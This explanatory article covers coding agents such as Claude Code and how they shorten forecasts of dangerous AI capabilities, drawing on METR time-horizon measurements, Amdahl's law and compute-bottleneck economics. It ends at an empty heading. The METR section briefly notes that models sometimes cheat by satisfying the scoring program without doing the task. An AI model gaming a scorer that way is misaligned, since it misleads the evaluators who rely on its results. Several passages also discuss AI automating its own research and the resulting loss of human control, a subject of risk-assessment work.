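# Claude Code, coding agents and estimates of the time until dangerous AI capabilities

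## Coding agents, AI timelines and dangerous capabilities

A coding agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can read, write, run and correct code over many steps without a person directing each one. The AI company Anthropic makes one called Claude Code, and its competitor OpenAI makes one called Codex. Both companies sell these agents to programmers and use them to build their next models.

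If AI helps to make better AI, abilities that could enable catastrophic harm may arrive sooner than forecasters expected. In 2026, some forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier and cited progress in coding agents as a reason. How strongly that progress supports earlier dates depends on what the agents do and which event each forecaster is predicting.

### How a coding agent works

A language model on its own produces only text. Engineers turn it into an agent by adding software that gives it a list of tools for tasks such as opening and editing files, running commands and searching the web. The software runs whichever tool the model's output specifies and returns the result as text for the model to continue from. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the work into gathering context, taking action and verifying the result, though in practice the three overlap.

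Anthropic's developer guide *Agent loop* follows one small job. A programmer asks the model to fix the failing tests in a file that handles logins. Tests are short programs that check whether other code works as it should. The model first requests a run of the tests, and three fail. It then requests the login code and its tests, edits the login code, and runs the tests again, and all three pass. The loop ends when the model reports the fix without requesting another tool. A bigger job, such as restructuring the login system, can take dozens of tool requests, and the programmer can cap the number of turns or the money spent.

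A coding agent can rerun the tests itself and act on any error message, whereas a chatbot's user has to paste in the suggested code, try it and report the error. Automatic checks also help in training. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, explains in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) that a company has a model attempt many problems, uses software to test which attempts worked, and reinforces the behaviour behind the successes. Code is unusually easy to check, which is a large part of why AI is better at coding than at most other work.

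An agent framework, also called a "scaffold" or "harness", is the software around the model. Claude Code is a framework, and the Claude models that run inside it are separate products, which Anthropic replaces every few months. The framework passes requests back and forth, keeps a project's standing instructions in the model's context, summarizes the session's history when it grows too long for the model to take in, and controls which actions need a person's approval. It also lets the model start helper agents that do part of the job and return a summary.

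When programmers report that Claude Code has become much better, the improvement may lie in the model or in the framework that runs it. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested whether the framework made a difference. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, usually runs them in plain frameworks of its own, the simplest of which is a loop where the model takes an action, is shown the result and repeats. METR compared Claude Opus 4.5 in that loop with the same model in Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-5 in another METR framework with GPT-5 in Codex. It measured the time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes at a stated success rate. It resampled the results many times to see how much of any difference could be due to chance. Claude Code had a longer time horizon than METR's framework in 50.7% of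 the samples, and Codex did in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

METR notes that the comparison has a weakness because people mostly use these products interactively, checking in and correcting course, while the test tasks had no user. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help, even though no one was there to respond.

Frameworks can matter a good deal on other work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reports that combining memory, context management and helper agents raised the model's score on a test of deep research from 70.48% to 85.30%. This is compatible with METR's finding, because Anthropic switched a set of techniques on and off, while METR swapped one working framework for another and tested software tasks instead of research questions. For software, at least with the models of 2025, large improvements credited to Claude Code probably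 came from the underlying model.

### From research preview to mass adoption

Anthropic's staff wrote their code by hand until about 2023, and for the next two years copied snippets from chatbots, according to the company's own history in *When AI builds itself*. Claude Code first appeared on 24 February 2025 (Willison 2025, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*), as a limited preview alongside a new model. Anthropic's post of the same title reports that in early testing, Claude Code completed in one pass some tasks that would take a person 45 minutes or more. The general release followed in May.

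Opinion of AI agents remained unenthusiastic for most of 2025. In October the programmer Andrej Karpathy called them "slop" and thought they would need another decade to work properly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November (Willison, 2025, *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*). By December Karpathy wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Wiblin says tens of thousands of others found that they could now leave the agent to work on a substantial project alone.

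Wiblin's explanation is that more data and computing power lowered the chance of a mistake at each step, until delegating a well-specified task became quicker than doing it. This happened without anyone removing the obstacles that sceptics used to cite, such as the inability of models to go on learning after their training. A modest improvement at each step can feel like a leap. If a task takes 50 steps and any one mistake ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes about 36% of such tasks, while one that does so 99.5% of the time finishes about 78%. Real agents catch some of their own mistakes, so the figures are only an illustration, but they show that a sudden change in usefulness need not mean an equally sudden change in the underlying technology.

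Adoption of Claude Code was fast. Anthropic (2026) reported that the product's run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had more than doubled since the start of the year, to over $2.5 billion in February 2026, and that weekly users had doubled in the same six weeks. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in *Claude Code is the Inflection Point* that the agent was writing 4% of public commits (saved changes) on the code-sharing site GitHub. Anthropic's stock-market filing of October 2026 gave no newer revenue or user count for Claude Code, according to Amplifying's *Claude Code*, a page that tracks coding tools. Anthropic's total sales reached $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

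### Timelines and dangerous capabilities

An AI timeline is a forecaster's estimate of when a stated AI capability will arrive. It is usually a probability distribution over dates, with some chance of arrival by the end of 2027, for example, and a larger chance by 2030. A median of 2032 means the forecaster thinks the capability is as likely as not to have arrived by then, not that it will arrive in that year. Two forecasters with the same median can still disagree in ways that matter a lot to anyone who has to prepare. For example, one might give a 5% chance of arrival by 2028 and the other 25%.

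Medians are comparable only if they refer to the same milestone, and often they do not. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives dates for two milestones. The first is an "Automated Coder", AI good enough that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding help. The second is AI that at least equals top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An AI could reach the first milestone and still fall well short of the second. The same person might therefore consistently answer, for example, 2029 when asked about the first and 2033 when asked about the second, and the two answers could be mistaken for a disagreement between forecasters.

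The worry is about dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could enable catastrophic harm, rather than about either milestone itself. Of these, advanced hacking is the closest to ordinary programming, since an agent that can find flaws to fix them can often find flaws to exploit. Anthropic says that its model Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software within the first weeks of Project Glasswing, a defensive programme.

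The fear about biological weapons is that a model could guide someone with modest training through making or altering a dangerous pathogen. Much of the difficulty lies in laboratory work, so a model's skill with software is weaker evidence of this ability than of abilities closer to coding.

Automating AI research belongs with these two partly because it could bring both of them sooner. It could also leave people with less control over the result, a risk that Anthropic raises for AI able to build its own successors. Outside evaluators were already testing for this capability in late 2025, when METR judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a low-risk step in that respect. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its safety policy for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", as quoted by Rijo. In another amended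 filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

### Faster coding, faster research, faster progress

Uplift is the factor by which AI help speeds up a person's work. With an uplift of 2, a programmer does two days' work in one. An uplift figure is hard to interpret without knowing which work it covers.

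A researcher at an AI company might spend two days of a five-day week writing code and the other three choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and making sense of the results. An agent that makes the coding four times as fast cuts those two days to half a day, so the week's work takes three and a half days. Research work as a whole is then only about 1.4 times as fast (5 ÷ 3.5). Coding now takes up just a seventh of the working time, so the next improvement in coding speed will save less. Wiblin makes the same point about AI companies in general, where coding takes up a falling share of what staff do as agents take it over.

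A third quantity is the pace of progress, meaning how much the best models improve per year. It depends on how fast the staff work and how much computing power they have for experiments and training. If everyone at a company works 1.4 times as fast but the number of chips stays the same, more experiments have to wait for those chips, and there is no reason to expect models to improve exactly 1.4 times as fast.

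Published figures often concern only one of these quantities. Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures the number of lines, not their value. When it polled 130 staff from its research teams in March, the median respondent estimated that their total output with Mythos Preview was about four times what it would have been without AI. Anthropic suspects the true figure was somewhat lower. Neither figure measures how much faster Claude itself was improving.

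### Three ways an estimate can shorten

Coding agents can shorten a forecaster's estimate just by being better than the forecaster expected. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of AI Futures Project moved their median dates for an Automated Coder about a year and a half earlier, mainly because agents had improved faster over the preceding months than the two had expected. The new estimates reflected better information about the true date, not a change in the date itself.

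Agents can also bring forward the actual date when dangerous capabilities arrive, by speeding up AI research. Researchers should reach a given milestone earlier with Claude Code than they would without it. How much earlier depends on how much faster coding speeds up research, and how much faster research speeds up AI progress.

Finally, coding agents change the date when dangerous capabilities arrive by bringing in money. Their sales can pay for more computing power, which allows larger training runs and more experiments. Wiblin argues that revenue reassures investors and covers the large fixed costs of research. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from charging by the amount of text processed. Agents suit this business well because they process a great deal of text during a long task. By November 2026 Anthropic had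 committed to about $895 billion of future spending, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure.

Claude Code accounts for only part of that. In February 2026 it brought in roughly $2.5 billion, or 18%, of Anthropic's $14 billion in run-rate revenue, although other companies' coding tools also run on Claude and add to coding's share. Investors have also supplied $141 billion, of which $131 billion was still in hand, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. But the commitments are more than six times the total the company has raised, and it can hardly meet them unless sales keep growing.

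Money also buys less computing power when chips are scarce. Wiblin reports that by July 2026 the rent for an AI chip from 2022 had risen by half since December, while the stock of machines that print advanced chips was growing by only about 20% a year. Some of the new revenue therefore goes to higher prices, and some of the chips one company secures would otherwise have gone to another. For example, Rijo reports that Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which it blamed mainly on $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice, at well above its long-term rates, and on a charge for matching its staff's donations. Chips used to serve customers are also unavailable for training the next model. Sales therefore bring forward the date of dangerous capabilities only to the extent that they add computing power for research.

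A real acceleration doesn't necessarily change forecasters' estimates. AI Futures Project already includes coding uplift in its forecasting model, so its forecasters have no reason to change their dates if the speed-up arrives on schedule. If agents helped build an impressive new AI model, their contribution is already part of the trend that the AI model extends. A forecaster who projects that trend forward and then adds a further speed-up for AI-assisted research counts part of their contribution twice.

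## How faster coding could speed up AI progress, and what limits it

A speed-up in coding produces a smaller speed-up in AI progress. For example, suppose a researcher spends half of a 40-hour week coding, and coding agents make that work ten times as fast. All the figures in this example are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, which comes from computer science, is the general rule behind the earlier example of a researcher's five-day week. If one part of a job takes up a fraction *f* of the total time and becomes *s* times as fast, while everything else stays the same, then:

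speed-up of the whole job = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ *s*)

In the example, coding drops from 20 hours to 2, and the other work still takes 20 hours. The week's work now takes 22 hours instead of 40, so it goes 1.82 times as fast. Even instant coding would leave the other 20 hours, so the speed-up can never exceed 2. The limit is lower when the accelerated part is a smaller share of the work. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in hardware design, calculates that an agent 20 times as fast at a fifth of the job makes the whole job only 1.235 times as fast, with a maximum of 1.25.

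The law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, which they may not. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) contrasts it with Gustafson's law, which applies when people use extra capacity to take on more work instead of finishing the same work sooner. The researcher might still code for 20 hours a week, get ten times as much code, and test ten versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which one to test. If code and other work count equally and can partly replace each other, research output rises by the square root of 10, or about 3.2 times. *The Novelty Bottleneck* predicts such gains mostly on routine problems, because human judgement is the slow part of new ones. The figure of 1.82 is therefore a cautious estimate, suited to a researcher whose projects each need a fixed amount of code.

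### From research labour to better algorithms

Better algorithms let a company reach the same capability with less computation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computation needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, had fallen 700-fold by 2026. Researchers find such improvements by coming up with ideas and testing them in experiments, which require chips.

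Economists describe this with a production function, a formula that relates inputs to output. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this one:

rate of improvement in *A* = *θ* × *A*^*φ* × *F*(*K*, *L*)^*λ*

*A* is the efficiency of the algorithms, *L* is research labour and *K* is computing power for experiments. *F* combines labour and computing power into a single amount of research effort, and *θ* sets the scale. The exponent *φ* determines whether past discoveries make the next one easier or harder. The exponent *λ* is below 1 if people working in parallel duplicate effort. This duplication should matter less for an agent that makes existing staff faster than for one that acts as additional staff.

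The simplest way to combine the two inputs is the Cobb-Douglas form. With equal weights, *F* is the square root of *K* × *L*, so doubling both inputs doubles research effort, while doubling only one multiplies it by about 1.41. In the example, labour becomes 1.82 times as productive and the number of chips stays the same. If *λ* is 1, algorithms improve about 1.35 times as fast (√1.82).

Equal weights are a guess. If companies spend where it does the most good, an input's share of spending should roughly equal its weight. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up around a third of the cost of training models. With a weight of one third for labour, the 1.35 would drop to 1.22.

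### Effective compute

Effective compute is the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. A company that doubles both has four times as much of it. Because the two factors multiply, their growth rates add, and a speed-up in algorithms counts only in proportion to their share of the total growth. If algorithms supply half of overall progress and growth in training computation stays on course, the example gives:

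0.5 + 0.5 × 1.35 = 1.17

Tom Davidson's *Speed-up calculator* takes the same last step, also with a share of one half. That share is reasonable. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that training computation has grown four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency three- to tenfold, which implies that algorithms have supplied roughly 40% to 60% of the growth in effective compute. Across that range, the result varies only from about 1.14 to 1.22.

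Making coding ten times as fast therefore yields about 14 months of AI progress in a year. Todd described a similar speedup in spring 2026 in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, where he judged that a 1.6-fold rise in researchers' productivity would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast.

The same calculation can start from overall progress and work back to the productivity of labour. For overall progress to double, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast, which would take a ninefold increase in labour productivity. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons this way from an estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace, to get an uplift of 4 to 9 for research labour as a whole. Coding alone could not achieve that in the example, where even instant coding only doubles a researcher's productivity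 and speeds up overall progress 1.21 times. If AI has doubled the pace, either agents do much more than write code or the example's weights are badly wrong.

### When agents also design and analyse experiments

Suppose the researcher spends 12 of the 20 non-coding hours designing experiments and analysing results, and the other 8 choosing projects, reading and attending meetings. If agents make the design and analysis four times as fast, those 12 hours fall to 3, and the week's work takes 13 hours instead of 22.

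| What agents speed up | Research labour | Algorithmic progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 10 times | 1.82× | 1.35× | 1.17× |
| Coding, to no time at all | 2× | 1.41× | 1.21× |
| Coding 10 times, design and analysis 4 times | 3.08× | 1.75× | 1.38× |
| All research work, 10 times | 10× | 3.16× | 2.08× |

Speeding up design and analysis moderately adds much more than speeding up coding further. Progress doubles only in the last row, where researchers also read, think and talk ten times as fast. Cotra points out that this requires much more than giving each researcher a team of ten, because a team of ten does not get ten times as much valuable work done.

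### Computing power for experiments

Nobody can tell by thought alone whether a new training method works, so even very fast researchers have to wait for chips.

The Cobb-Douglas form understates this problem because it lets labour make up for missing chips without limit. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, is 1 in this form. If it is below 1, a fixed stock of chips limits output no matter how much labour is added. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers an estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing. If that value held for AI research, unlimited labour with a fixed stock of chips would make algorithms improve at most about six times as fast. Other estimates from the wider economy imply limits between 2 and 100 times as fast.

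The ceiling hardly matters for a speed-up as small as the one in the example. With labour 1.82 times as productive, the manufacturing estimate gives an algorithmic speed-up of 1.32 instead of 1.35. If labour became 100 times as productive, the same estimate would give a speed-up of 3.9 instead of 10. So the bottleneck is a weak objection to claims of a small gain from coding agents, but a serious one to forecasts of runaway progress after AI takes over all research.

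Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity using 2014–2024 data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They looked at how each company's mix of staff and chips changed as computation became cheaper relative to wages. Their first model gave 2.58, meaning that labour replaces computing power easily. Their second model counted only experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs, and gave −0.10. The elasticity cannot be negative in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that labour cannot replace such experiments at all.

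The data are too poor to choose between the two. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and, lacking better records, assumed that every company in every year used one third as much computing power for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. An error in the assumed ratio would matter little if the true ratio was constant, but if it changed over the decade, both results could be unreliable.

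Forethought's main reply to the bottleneck argument is that better algorithms also make experiments need less compute, so the same chips can run more of them. Algorithmic progress did not slow down over the past ten years, even though the world's capacity to run experiments near the size of the largest models shrank, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips. This counts against the objection that those large experiments are the ones that matter. Forethought adds that economists usually study cases where the ratio of labour to capital changes by a factor of about two, and that they count additional workers, not smarter ones. These are good reasons to distrust applying a limit estimated from manufacturing to AI research, although they don't establish what the limit in AI research is.

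In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine an AI company with the same computing power as today's but fewer researchers and less time. They argue that anyone who expects that company to progress much more slowly should expect a company with many fast automated researchers to progress much faster. But losing labour can slow progress more than adding labour speeds it up, which weakens the inference. With an elasticity of about 0.7, cutting labour to a tenth would slow algorithmic progress to a quarter of its pace, while multiplying labour by ten would speed it up only 2.4 times.

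Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, observes that Anthropic's progress sped up without any faster growth in training computation. This is evidence against the most extreme version of the bottleneck, in which extra labour barely helps unless the number of chips also grows faster. It doesn't rule out a ceiling at several times today's pace, which Davidson finds more plausible.

Coding agents also need chips. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents internally had grown 100-fold in six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. If agents took a fifth of the chips set aside for experiments in the example, the algorithmic speed-up would fall from 1.35 to 1.21.

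Chips for training may matter as well as chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that some algorithmic improvements help mainly in very large training runs. If so, researchers could find these improvements early and still have to wait for the hardware to use them. They also suggest that this pattern may exist because researchers expected computing power to keep growing and so looked for algorithms suited to large runs. If that growth stopped, researchers might find improvements suited to smaller runs.

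### Ideas that get harder to find

Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. In fields from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort. AI seems to follow the same pattern. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency grew about threefold a year, while research staff and experimental computing power also roughly tripled each year. On these figures, the return to research is 1, meaning that efficiency grew at the same rate as research effort.

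A speed-up that happens only once therefore fades. Suppose the example's researchers become more productive on a single day and never improve again. At first, algorithms improve 1.35 times as fast as they otherwise would. But the researchers use up the easier ideas sooner, and with a return of 1, after a year algorithms are improving only about 1.09 times as fast. The company's algorithms end up about 35% more efficient than they would have been, so it reaches each later level of effective compute only about seven weeks sooner.

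Coding agents have improved repeatedly, and each improvement can offset some of the growing difficulty. Cotra stresses that AI's contribution has to keep rising just to hold progress at a new, faster pace, so she raises her estimate of the uplift in research labour from 4–9 to about 10 after several months of faster progress.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate what it would take for better AI to supply that rising contribution by itself, so that progress keeps accelerating with no growth in staff or chips. They measure improvement by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines many benchmarks, and find that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They then take the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported with Mythos Preview and spread it over the 16 points that separate the Claude models of February 2025 and mid-2026.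 That comes to about 9% a point, which is too little, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate.

The conclusion that the feedback is too weak depends heavily on the assumed return to research. The 15% threshold assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate of ten times. If research effort grew at the same rate, the higher estimate would lower the threshold to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. The 9% is also an average over a period that began when the models helped little, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the benefit per point has been rising. Their calculation is therefore better evidence that the feedback was too weak in 2025 than that it is too weak now.

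Agents may also speed up some kinds of research much more than others, which could produce a spurt of progress followed by a stall. For example, if the low-level code that runs a model uses its chips at 50% of their potential, optimising that code can at most double its speed. After that, further progress depends on algorithms, which agents are less able to improve.

### Research taste

Research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing, may be among the last parts of the job that agents take over. Faster coding doesn't reduce the time this work takes, so under Amdahl's law it limits the overall speed-up. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law* applied the law to a well-known scenario of very rapid AI progress. A follow-up, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, conceded that the essay had partly misread what the scenario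 meant by a superhuman AI researcher, but remained skeptical of the largest speed-ups. The definition matters because the law limits the gains from automating only part of a job. If AI becomes better than people at every part, including choosing what to do, human work will no longer slow research down, although experiments will still take time.

Research taste also matters more than the time researchers spend using it would suggest. Forethought describes a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median answer was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but if the effect is anywhere near that large, improving agents' judgement would be far more valuable than another tenfold increase in their coding speed.

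Better judgement would also ease the shortage of chips, because a researcher who starts with the right experiment needs fewer chips. The AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected computing power to remain a bottleneck even with abundant AI labour, but thought that better-designed and better-chosen experiments could yield many more insights from the same chips. Their estimates of the overall speed-up ranged from 2 to 20 times.

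Some signs suggest that agents' judgement is improving. In an Anthropic comparison that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people did 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. However, choosing the next step in a project that a person has already framed is easier than deciding which project to start.

### Checking what agents write

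Someone has to check an agent's work. If the researcher in the example spends 6 hours a week checking code that once took 20 hours to write, the week's work takes 28 hours instead of 22. The speed-up of research labour falls from 1.82 to 1.43, and that of overall progress from 1.17 to about 1.10. Mistakes that nobody catches do more harm, because an experiment with a hidden bug wastes chip time and may lead people to abandon a good idea.

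Researchers throw away much of their code after one experiment, so it needs less careful checking, and for some tasks the checking can be automated. If an agent is trying to make a program run faster, timing the program and testing that its output hasn't changed will mostly show whether the agent succeeded. But the merits of a new model design may become clear only after an expensive training run. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to help most with work that is easy to verify, such as making models cheaper to run, and less with designing new architectures. Agents can also review one another's code, which saves time as long as they don't miss the same errors.

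### Revenue and chip supply

Revenue from coding agents can pay for more chips, which speeds up AI progress even where faster coding can't. In the example, doubling the computing power for experiments would make algorithms improve 1.41 times as fast, slightly more than the 1.35 times from coding ten times as fast. Doubling the computing power for training would also provide five or six months of the usual growth in that computing power at once.

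Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in April 2026, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it hit a $30 billion revenue run rate*. It passed $47 billion in May, and SiliconANGLE (2026) named Claude Code as one of the main contributors. Sacra's *Anthropic* estimates that it reached $80 billion by the end of October. When a company is growing fast, its run rate is higher than the revenue it has actually earned. In its latest stock-market filing, Anthropic reported revenue of $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $17.0 billion for the first three quarters of 2026. Quarterly growth therefore slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

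Claude Code reached $1 billion in annualised revenue within six months of its public launch, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. In February it accounted for 18% of Anthropic's revenue. At that share, its annualised revenue would have been about $14 billion by the end of October, but the share may well have changed.

The cost of serving customers limits how much of this money can go to research. Wiblin reports that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models rose from 38% to over 70% in the year to May 2026, which left more of each dollar of sales for research, staff and new chips. In the third quarter, the company spent more than it had left and went from an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter to a loss. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies still finance their spending largely from outside investment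 rather than revenue.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. Higher sales cannot quickly raise that rate. Computing power used to get about 30% cheaper each year, but rents rose by half between December 2025 and July 2026. A company that had budgeted for the usual decline could have rented only a little over half as much computing power as it planned. Local opposition also led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

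Revenue can affect timelines even if the supply of chips is fixed. A dangerous capability arrives when the first company develops it, and a leading company can make that happen sooner by outbidding its competitors for chips. But it has to use those chips for research, and it also needs chips to serve its customers.

In spring 2026 Todd predicted that Anthropic could not sustain its growth rate because there was not enough computing power to meet demand. The slowdown in the third quarter fits that prediction, although demand may also have cooled. Suppose a company splits its chips evenly between customers and research, and then doubles its total. If customers take three quarters of the new chips, computing power for research grows by only half. In the example, algorithms would improve 1.22 times as fast, compared with 1.41 times if research had received half of the new chips.

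## What coding agents can do on their own

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how much a coding agent can do without help. A model with a time horizon of two hours has about an even chance of completing a software task that takes a skilled person two hours. The agent usually works several times faster than the person. It may still fail at much of what an office worker does in two hours, because METR tests only a particular kind of task.

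### How METR measures a time horizon

The suite that METR used for most of 2026 contains 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). Some are as small as looking up a fact, while others involve training a machine-learning model. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result.

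METR first works out how long each task takes people. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them much the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. About four people usually attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which is less distorted by one very slow person than an ordinary average would be. It uses an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks where it couldn't get a valid time this way, often because too few people succeeded.

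The agent then attempts each task six times, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. Staff review suspicious runs for cheating, where a model satisfies the scoring program without doing the work. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve for each model, which relates the probability of success *p* to the task's length *t*:

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* × log₂(*t*)

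The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A more capable model has a higher *α*, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of *t*, doubling a task's length lowers the odds by the same proportion whether it goes from one hour to two or from ten hours to twenty. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, which is 2 to the power *α* ÷ *β*. The 80% time horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

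GPT-5, for example, had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR results that the forum user tdo (2025) posted in *tdko's Shortform*. With *t* in minutes, those two points imply that *α* is about 4.0 and *β* about 0.56, so each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by 43%. The same curve predicts a 95% chance of success on a four-minute task and a 26% chance on an eight-hour one.

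Longer tasks offer more opportunities for a fatal mistake, but that explains only part of why the 80% figure is shorter. If GPT-5 had been equally likely to fail in each minute's worth of human work, its 80% time horizon would have been about 44 minutes, not 25.

The rest of the gap arises because tasks that take people the same amount of time can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its average success rate therefore reaches 80% only on tasks so short that few are too hard for it. The 80% figure is more relevant for someone who wants to delegate work without checking it closely, though it still allows one failure in five.

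### From minutes to at least 16 hours

METR introduced the 50% time horizon in March 2025. Its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reports that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The leading models of the time succeeded on almost all tasks that took people under four minutes and on fewer than 10% of those that took more than about four hours. METR was less sure of the exact rate than of the general pattern, and thought the rate was between one and four doublings a year.

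Growth since then has been towards the fast end of that range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a time horizon of 59 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, had a time horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, the figure quoted in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). The uncertainty was already large. *This is the most misunderstood graph in AI* (Huckins, 2026) gives a range of roughly 2 to 20 hours for Opus 4.5.

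Claude Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months later, with a time horizon of about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). The result surprised Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and had predicted in January that the best time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By early March, she considered that forecast much too conservative, though she warned against taking the 12 hours literally (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

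In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours. It warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite, so the result gives little indication of how far the model exceeded that figure. Even if it was only 16 hours, the time horizon of Anthropic's models had doubled four times from 59 minutes in under 14 months, or about once every three and a half months.

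The choice of tasks also affects the estimated pace. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, the estimated doubling time since 2019 remained 196 days, but the estimate since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, even though the models had not changed.

METR released its next major update on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates the doubling time at about 3.6 months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite, and others that were more open-ended. The new tasks were needed because the old suite could no longer show whether growth was continuing.

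### When agents might complete a month's work

A working month is about 167 hours. Increasing the time horizon from 16 hours to 167 requires 3.4 doublings, which would take about 12 months at 3.6 months per doubling, or about 24 months at the older rate of seven months per doubling. Counting from the release of Mythos Preview in April 2026, the best models would reach a month-long time horizon in about April 2027 or April 2028.

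If the length of tasks that models can complete had kept doubling every seven months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release in February 2025, models would have reached month-long tasks in mid-2029. They have since improved faster than that, so they would now reach month-long tasks more than a year sooner even if growth returned to its former pace.

An error in the starting point shifts the date less than an error in the growth rate, which affects every doubling still to come. METR calculated in 2025 that measurements wrong by a factor of ten would shift the date by about two years. At the faster growth rate, they would shift it by one year. The calculation assumes that the growth rate stays constant, so whatever has been lengthening time horizons, including more computing power and better training, must continue to do so. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the models released up to March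 2025 much better than a straight line did, but a good fit to past data can't be used to predict when growth will slow down or speed up.

The extrapolation is also for a success rate of only 50%. If the 80% time horizon stays as far behind the 50% horizon as it was for GPT-5, reaching the same task length will take another two and a half doublings. Agents would then have an 80% chance of completing a month-long task around the start of 2028 at the faster rate, or in the second half of 2029 at the slower one.

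Finally, the calculation assumes that month-long tasks are harder than day-long ones in much the same way that day-long tasks are harder than hour-long ones. METR counts something as a long task only if it can't easily be split into independent pieces, so a thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as one long task. A month-long task might be debugging a complicated system in which each repair exposes a new fault, and in the fourth week an agent would have to use what it learned in the first. Agents may find this disproportionately hard, but people also forget things and lose time over a month, so agents may instead find it easier than expected.

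### Can the tasks and human times be trusted?

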